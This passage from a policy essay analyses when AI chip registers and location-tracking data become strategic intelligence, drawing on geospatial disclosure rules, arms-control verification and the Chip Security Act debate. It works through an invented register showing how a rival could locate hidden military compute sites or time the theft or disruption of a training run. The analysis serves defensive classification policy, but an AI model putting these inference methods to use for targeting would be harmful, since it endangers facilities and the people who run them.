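These percentages are the researchers' judgements. They did not have teams plan mock attacks with and without the data. They also rated each dataset separately, so the Northfield invoice and the tender notice would both look harmless in such a survey, although together they reveal the navy's cluster. The study was about attacks on particular places, and a table of chips per company might be useless to a bomber but valuable to another government planning its own AI programme.

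The Federal Geographic Data Committee, which coordinates mapping data across US agencies, turned much the same questions into a procedure in its 2005 guidelines on access to geospatial data:

1. Did this organisation create the data? If not, it should follow the instructions of the organisation that did.
2. Would the data help somebody select a target or plan an attack?
3. Is the information difficult to observe and unavailable from open sources?
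4. Do the security costs of publishing it outweigh the benefits to society?
5. If so, could the organisation remove the risk by changing the data, for example by deleting a field or replacing records with totals?
6. If changing the data would not work, how should it restrict access, use or further sharing?

A "no" to question 2, 3 or 4 means that the data need no protection. The address of the Stargate site in Abilene would get a "no" at question 3, because anyone can see the site from above. A list of its tenants might reach question 5, and the agency could then list the site without naming its tenants. Under the guidelines, removing the sensitive part is preferable to withholding a whole dataset.

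Question 3 tests whether a release would disclose anything new, which makes the procedure more informative than a rule that all site-level data are secret. The answer can change, since a small data centre that is hard to find this year may be on a public map next year. An agency would also have to repeat the questions whenever it combined two datasets, because the combination might fail even if each dataset had passed alone.

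### When verification itself exposes a country

An agency can withhold data from the public and still have to show them to a rival. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that having to reveal such information to a rival is the main obstacle to arms control. A country will not limit its weapons unless it can check that its rival is doing the same. But monitoring detailed enough to catch cheating may also reveal how weak the rival is, or where to strike it. The rival may then prefer an arms race to an agreement.

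The argument is that an agreement is possible only if a country can reveal enough detail to reliably expose cheating without making an attack on it more attractive. If inspectors need to know which building holds each cluster, but the country would feel safe revealing only totals per province, no level of detail will satisfy both sides.

Coe and Vaynman support this with three cases: Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms races between the great powers before the Second World War, and the Cold War. They calculate that these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq's government feared that the United States would use the inspections to attack it. Reports in 1999 that American intelligence had used the United Nations inspection commission to eavesdrop on Iraqi officials suggest the fear was reasonable.

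Such cases are hard to interpret because a government that wants to cheat also has a reason to refuse inspectors, and it will say it is worried about security. Iraq did hide weapons programmes in the early 1990s. The Cold War offers better evidence because the security risks of monitoring changed. Soviet leaders resisted inspections for decades, but by 1972 both sides had satellites that could count missile silos, and they agreed to limits that satellites could check. Since each side could already see the other's silos, the agreement exposed little new information.

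Iran raised the same complaint after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of helping their enemies, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. No public evidence shows that inspectors' data guided the strikes, and the main sites had been publicly known for years. But even a mistaken suspicion of this kind can cause an agreement to break down.

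People usually reply that inspections can be designed to reveal less, which lowers d or raises e. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a site cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose a limited number of rooms at random. New START allowed a country to cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their shapes.

*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead without learning its design. The owner first secretly loads a set of detectors with counts chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring them all to the same total. The inspector then fires neutrons through the object into the detectors. The inspector would see uneven totals if the object were a fake, but learns nothing about the design of a genuine warhead. The inspector also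 chooses at random which of the loaded detectors to use on the object and which on a trusted reference warhead, so an owner who loaded them to hide a fake would risk being caught. A later experiment tested the method on arrangements of metal cubes instead of warheads.

A simpler version could work for a chip register. A country with 10,000 entries could give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, which reveals nothing about the entry but would no longer match if somebody altered it. The inspectors would pick 100 entries at random, and the country would reveal those and let them visit the sites. If 3% of all entries are false, the inspectors would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false entry while seeing 1% of the register.

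Repeated inspections would expose more of the entries, about 11% after twelve monthly inspections with fresh random samples. The method would also miss chips that the country had never listed, so inspectors would still need shipping records or satellite images. If the agreement limited total computing power, inspectors would have to learn the total no matter how the entries were covered or sampled, and the total may be what the country most wants to hide.

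### Why these lines may not suit chips

All three reporting regimes published totals and restricted the records behind them, so there is ample precedent for doing the same with chips. UNIDIR's *A New START Model for Transparency in Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) includes sample reports in the New START style for all five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, which suggests that others could adopt such a format. But these precedents are better evidence of what governments and companies would accept than of what is safe, because Russia asked for secrecy in a negotiation and Microsoft asked for it in a consultation.

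Nobody attacked a missile base during New START's fifteen years, but fear of retaliation would probably have prevented an attack even if both countries had published every coordinate. The lack of attacks therefore does not prove that the treaty drew the line between public totals and secret detail in the right place. The EU database has existed only since 2024 and has never been complete. A rival that benefited from either set of totals would have had no reason to announce it.

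A few companies hold a large share of AI chips, which creates a further problem. Suppose a country has 1,002 operators. Two of them have 2 million and 1.5 million chips, and the other thousand have 100 each. The second-largest company could subtract its own chips from the national total and estimate the leader's fleet to within 5%, so the total would fail the p% rule with p = 10. It would still meet a minimum of three contributors, like the EU's for its averages, or even a minimum of a thousand.

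## At what level chip records become strategic intelligence

The chip register in this example is invented, because no government has published one. It lists one million AI chips, which five operators run at twelve sites. Each row gives a chip's serial number, owner, site and delivery date, and the number of operations it performed each month.

| Operator | Chips at each site | Operator total |
|---|---|---|
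| A | Site 1: 200,000; site 2: 100,000; site 3: 60,000; site 4: 40,000 | 400,000 |
| B | Site 5: 150,000; site 6: 100,000; site 7: 50,000 | 300,000 |
| C | Site 8: 120,000; site 9: 60,000 | 180,000 |
| D | Site 10: 80,000; site 11: 20,000 | 100,000 |
| E | Site 12: 20,000 | 20,000 |

Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and accounts for 1,500 watts of its site's power. These figures match xAI's Colossus, which in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, a peak speed of 2 × 10^20 operations per second and a power requirement of 300 megawatts, according to Pilz and colleagues. Newer chips are faster, so using them would raise the totals but not change how the levels compare.

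The rival in this example starts with public information. Its maps show the six sites with at least 80,000 chips, each of which needs 120 megawatts or more. The other six sites need 90 megawatts or less and are not on any map, because outsiders tend to miss small sites. One of them, site 12, is in an ordinary industrial building where operator E works for the military. The rival estimates from sales figures that the country has between 700,000 and 1.3 million chips.

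### One chip, one shipment, one site

A single row usually gives the rival very little. A row from site 1, for example, only confirms that a well-known data centre contains a certain model of chip. But a row from site 12 discloses the address of a military contractor's cluster. The other 19,999 rows from site 12 repeat that address, so the first one does most of the damage to the site's secrecy.

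The rival would therefore need very few rows to find all twelve of the country's sites. A random row has a 2% chance of coming from site 12, so the chance of missing that site after n rows is 0.98^n. Thirty-five rows give about an even chance of finding it. With 250 rows, or 0.025% of the register, there is about a 99% chance that all twelve sites appear at least once. Those rows would also show roughly how the chips are distributed among the sites, since about 50 rows would come from site 1, give or take six.

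A thief would rarely get a random sample, though. A freight forwarder's files cover only its own customers, and 250 rows from site 1 would reveal only one address, which the rival already had.

A shipment record covers more chips but is useful for less time. Suppose a record shows that 8,000 chips are due at site 8 in ten days. The rival learns that operator C is expanding and roughly when the new chips will be in use. Until the chips arrive, the route and date could also help the rival intercept or tamper with them. After that, the record mostly helps the rival estimate the country's total stock, of which 8,000 chips are less than 1%.

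Officials still have good reason to keep shipment records, because location checks cannot cover chips in transit and smugglers move chips in batches of this size. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the proposal for a central register, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smuggled quantities range from a handful of GPUs to shipments of 10,000.

A full site record adds the number of chips and could add the tenant's name. For the six smaller sites, the address would also be new to the rival. A rival that wanted to destroy as much computing power as possible would choose site 1, which has 20% of the chips, and could do so without the register. The register would help more if the rival wanted to disrupt military work and so chose site 12, which has 2%.

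### Operator and national totals

Operator totals show which companies matter. Operator A has 400,000 chips, so that is the most it could use in one training run, and only if it managed to connect its four sites. Knowing these totals would help a rival decide which company to spy on, recruit from or try to cut off from suppliers. Some companies' totals may already be public.

The totals contain no addresses, which protects operators A to D fairly well. Operator E has only one site, so its total is also the count for site 12. If E's registered office is at that site, anyone can find the address in a public list of companies.

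The national total is most useful for estimating capacity. It replaces the rival's range of 700,000 to 1.3 million chips with a single figure, which could influence how many chips the rival buys or how hard it tries to restrict the other country's supply. Pilz and colleagues mention a friendlier use for this kind of information, helping governments judge how competitive they are in AI. The total is almost worthless for sabotage or a military strike because it does not show where any of the chips are.

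### Monthly national figures

A series of national totals also shows how fast the country's stock of chips is growing. If the country had 700,000 chips in January and a million in December, it gained about 27,000 a month. The rival can use that rate to project future totals, though a new export rule or a shortage of electricity could make the projection wrong.

National usage figures can also reveal that a large new workload has started. Suppose the country's chips normally perform 6.5 × 10^26 operations in a 30-day month, a quarter of their maximum. In March, operator B starts a training run at site 6, which raises the site's use from 10% of its maximum to 40%. The national figure goes up by 7.8 × 10^25 operations, or 12%. If it usually varies by less than 5% from month to month, the rival will notice the increase.

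The rival can then compare the increase with the list of sites. At 40% of maximum speed, a site needs at least 75,000 chips to add that many operations in a month. If all the extra work is at one site, it must be site 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 or 10. These are the six sites already on public maps, so the rival can use a national series that contains no addresses to draw up a short list of places to watch.

### Usage by site

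Usage records for each site would remove the need for a short list. They would also show the size of the run, which can be calculated as follows:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation here means the share of the chips' maximum speed that they actually achieve. For 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the calculation is

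100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

A record of location and quantity gives only an upper limit on computation, 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. A rival that knew about the 100,000 chips might guess that a run would last between 30 and 180 days at 20% to 50% utilisation. Its estimates would range from 5 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^26 operations, a fifteenfold difference. Usage records would show the months in which the run took place and allow a fairly close estimate of its size.

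Sites 2 and 6 look the same in a record of chips and addresses, since each has 100,000 chips. Suppose site 2 answers users' questions at a steady 15% utilisation all year, while site 6 rises from 10% to 40% for three months before returning to 10%. The monthly figures make site 6 the obvious candidate for a training run, but they don't prove it, because a new customer with thousands of small jobs could produce the same increase. A company could also split one run across several sites, and then each site's record would show only part of it.

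How a register measures use affects the answer. A chip can be busy every second and still perform only 40% of its maximum number of operations. Someone with only a log of the hours the chips were busy might therefore estimate the run at 7.8 × 10^26 operations, two and a half times its true size.

Real telemetry can be more precise than that. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what its Fleet Intelligence software collects from each machine. Besides general utilisation and power, the software records how often each chip uses its tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI work, and how much traffic passes over NVLink, which connects neighbouring chips. Heavy NVLink traffic across a whole site for three months would make one large job more likely than thousands of small ones. The software also tracks integer arithmetic on the tensor cores, which is common when companies run compressed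 models for users.

A rival that knows the size and timing of a training run could better estimate when a new model will appear and decide whether to hurry a competing release. It could also better time an attempt to steal the finished model or disrupt its training. The gain from disruption may be modest, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can restart from the latest one.

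### Why the levels do not form one scale

The relative danger of these levels, from a single chip to usage by site, depends on the decision that the rival has to make.

| What the rival obtains | Uncertainty about the number of chips | New addresses | Run at site 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total | Falls from a range of 600,000 to zero | 0 | Not visible |
| Address and count of site 12 | Almost unchanged | 1 | Not visible |
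| All twelve addresses, without counts | Falls somewhat once analysts study the buildings | 6 | Not visible |
| Monthly operations at each site, without addresses or counts | Almost unchanged | 0 | Size and timing visible, but not the place |

The most revealing item differs by column. To rank all the items together, an official would have to decide how much a better estimate of capacity matters compared with a new target, and nothing in the register can settle that. The notation V(S) for the value of a set of records leaves out the same choice, since V differs for each decision.

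A single classification level would therefore be a poor fit for the whole register. A country that wants to appear strong could publish its national total but keep the address of a particular site secret. A country that already publishes the addresses of its data centres for planning reasons might hide only its total and its usage records. But it could also need to show a rival the total to make an agreement possible, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

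### How completeness changes a list of sites

The share of sites that a list covers is a poor measure of how much the list reveals. The six largest sites in the register have 750,000 chips and the six smallest have 250,000. A list of half the sites could therefore account for anywhere from 25% to 75% of the country's computing power.

Twelve sites are too few to show what a nearly complete list would reveal. Suppose instead that the million chips are in 500 smaller sites. The rival has found 800 buildings that might hold AI chips, and all 500 real sites are among them. It knows the number 500 but not which buildings are the real ones, so each building has about a 63% chance. Then it obtains a list with a random selection of the sites:

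| Sites on the list | Buildings not on the list | Chance that an unlisted building has AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (2%) | 790 | 62% |
| 250 (50%) | 550 | 45% |
| 495 (99%) | 305 | 1.6% |

With 2% of the sites, the rival gains ten addresses and learns almost nothing about the other buildings. With 50%, it has many targets but is still unsure about each of the remaining 550 buildings. With 99%, it can ignore nearly all of the remaining 305. This calculation has no sharp threshold. Finding the last five sites only lowers the chance that a remaining building is a site from 1.6% to zero. As with the 498 missile silos out of 500, a list of 495 sites is not very different from a list of 494.

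The result changes if the government removed the five missing sites because they belong to the military. Suppose the listed sites have 940,000 chips and the government has also published a national total of one million. The five missing sites must then have 60,000 chips, or 12,000 each on average, about six times as many as a typical listed site. At 1,500 watts per chip, that is about 18 megawatts each. If only 12 of the 305 unlisted buildings have an electricity supply of roughly that size, the chance that any one of those 12 is a missing site rises from 1.6% to about 42%.

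The government could prevent the subtraction by leaving the military chips out of the published total. It could also withhold 245 ordinary sites chosen at random, so that the five military sites were among 250 withheld. But withholding so many would make the list useless to anyone who needed to look up a particular site, and the military sites could still stand out by their size.

A rival that steals a list of a country's data centres can estimate how complete it is by comparing it with a list of its own. If the rival has independently found 100 sites and 50 of them are on the stolen list, the stolen list probably covers about half of the country's sites. If the stolen list has 250 entries, the country has about 500 sites. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and seeing how many they catch again. The method assumes that the two lists are independent,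 but large data centres are more likely to be on both. That would make the stolen list seem more complete than it is, and the rival could wrongly rule out small sites.

### The dispute over tracking chips

Critics and supporters of the Chip Security Act disagree about whether tracking would expose sensitive sites. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, warns that tracking could create a "global digital footprint" that broadcasts sensitive locations. He also argues that location beacons, GPS components and "call home" features would be open to manipulation and attack. Hoefer wrote in the month the bill was introduced, and he gives no example of a site that tracking would expose.

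Supporters reply that a check can confirm a broad region without revealing anything else. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Dorsey (2026) writes that delay-based checks can be precise enough to confirm the country "without sending any additional data". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, defends the bill in *The Chip Security Act*. It puts the precision at about 50 miles and says the location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

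CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the checks could be more precise, with an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with a 50-mile radius covers about 7,900 square miles, and one with a 20-mile radius covers about 1,300. If every 100 square miles contains one building that could be a data centre, the rival would have 79 candidates in the larger circle and 13 in the smaller one.

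For most sites in the invented register, either circle would add little. The six large sites are already on public maps, and the circle around site 12 would include every other industrial building in the area. But a small site in a remote district with no other candidates would stand out, as military bases did on the Strava heatmap.

The supporters therefore have the better argument about a single timing check. Hoefer's warning applies better to a beacon that transmits exact coordinates, but Transformer notes that GPS signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data centre walls. His warning also conflicts with his argument that a chip's location means little without context, such as who is using it, because a lack of context would limit what a rival could learn as well as what regulators could. He could reply that only law-abiding operators would send accurate data, so tracking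 would expose them without catching smugglers.

The supporters' argument is weaker for the full system that the bill allows. Some of the most sensitive data centres have no outside network connection, so they cannot answer a timing check. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that they could use an audit, an inventory or a company's certification instead. An inventory would identify the exact building, so unless these sites used certification, the promised 50-mile precision would not apply to some of those that most need it. CSET also recommends combining timing checks with a small number of physical inspections, for which inspectors would need addresses.

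A set of timing checks may also reveal more than a single check. Network delays only make a chip seem farther away, so the shortest of 20,000 replies from one hall gives the best estimate of the hall's distance. Somebody who stole all the replies could probably narrow down the hall's location more than somebody who stole one, but not to a single building, because an indirect cable route lengthens every reply. If the log identified the customer, however, the number of replies would give operator E's total.

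Hoefer would prefer regulators to monitor who acquires chips and how they use them. This might catch more smugglers, but the records would identify tenants and describe their usage, which a rival would find harder to learn elsewhere than the addresses of large data centres. His alternative could therefore be worse for secrecy than the tracking he opposes.

### What the dispute turns on

How much the records reveal depends largely on what the company or agency keeps after each check. Eastland reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants each exported chip tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". For that purpose, a system could store "pass" or "fail" and delete the timing. From a "pass", a thief would learn only that the chip had not gone to a barred country. But checking whether a chip is still at its declared site requires keeping the site's address.

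Fleet Intelligence keeps much more than that, including each GPU's serial number, a machine identifier that survives restarts, and the machine's public internet address. According to Nvidia's *Settings*, it keeps data for 365 days by default, though the user can change this. A thief who broke in once could see all of a 90-day training run and the normal level of use before it. If the data were kept for only 30 days, that thief could see at most a third of the run, but a thief with continuing access could copy each month's data before it was deleted.

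NVIDIA says that the software collects only machine telemetry and state data, and it lets customers review the source code. That should keep models and training data out of the records, but telemetry is what a rival would need to estimate the size and timing of a run. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund acknowledges that power patterns "could reveal AI training schedules", and argues that location checks are harmless by comparison because companies already collect this more intrusive data. The comparison is fair for a location check on its own, but it is less reassuring when one system holds both kinds of data, because location shows which building the telemetry describes. The version that NVIDIA plans to require of foreign neoclouds may collect fewer fields than the current documentation lists.

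How easily records can be linked matters just as much. According to TechSpot, the Fleet Intelligence dashboard shows a customer's whole fleet, each site and each machine, so it already covers several levels of the invented register. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes for version 1.6 say that the public API, which lets other software retrieve data automatically, now gives access to all the dashboard's data. A thief with a customer's credentials could presumably download that customer's records in bulk, but would need other credentials, or access to Nvidia's own systems, to get everyone's.

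Deleting names and serial numbers would prevent only some links, since a reader could still recognise six of the twelve sites in the invented register by their number of chips. The chips themselves may also be recognisable. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel identified individual GPUs by hardware characteristics instead of their keys, with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. They designed the method to check chips whose keys an attacker might have stolen. Their result does not show that ordinary usage records contain enough information to identify individual GPUs.

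The third question is how much of this is already public. Pilz and colleagues found that their dataset, which covered a small share of world capacity, included about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs, so the biggest sites are easier to find than the average chip. For those sites, Hoefer's fear about locations has largely come true without any tracking law. Their monthly usage is rarely public, so a leak of usage records would disclose more.

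### Which thresholds rest on evidence

Some thresholds in this example can be calculated. A random sample of 250 rows will almost certainly reveal all twelve sites, and no site with fewer than 75,000 chips could have caused the jump in March on its own. Both numbers are specific to the invented register. A government could calculate thresholds from real data once it had decided which secret it was protecting.

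Other thresholds are supported by experience with similar cases. Analysts have difficulty locating sites below 100 megawatts, so that figure is a reasonable guide to which addresses are still secret, though better satellites will lower it. Reconstruction of the 2010 census showed that detailed tables about small groups can reveal individual records, and twelve sites are a very small group. The reconstruction did not establish how many data centres a table must cover to be safe.

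The remaining thresholds are judgements. No known evidence shows that 20 miles is too precise and 50 miles is safe, that 365 days is too long to keep telemetry, or that a list becomes dangerous at 50% or 99% of sites. My calculations show how a rival's knowledge changes at those points, but not how much the change would help the rival.

A cautious government could reasonably treat a site record as strategic intelligence once it includes a non-public address, a sensitive tenant's name or monthly usage. It could treat the national total as strategic only if it wants to keep rivals uncertain about its capacity. An official more worried about an arms race than an attack might protect the total first.
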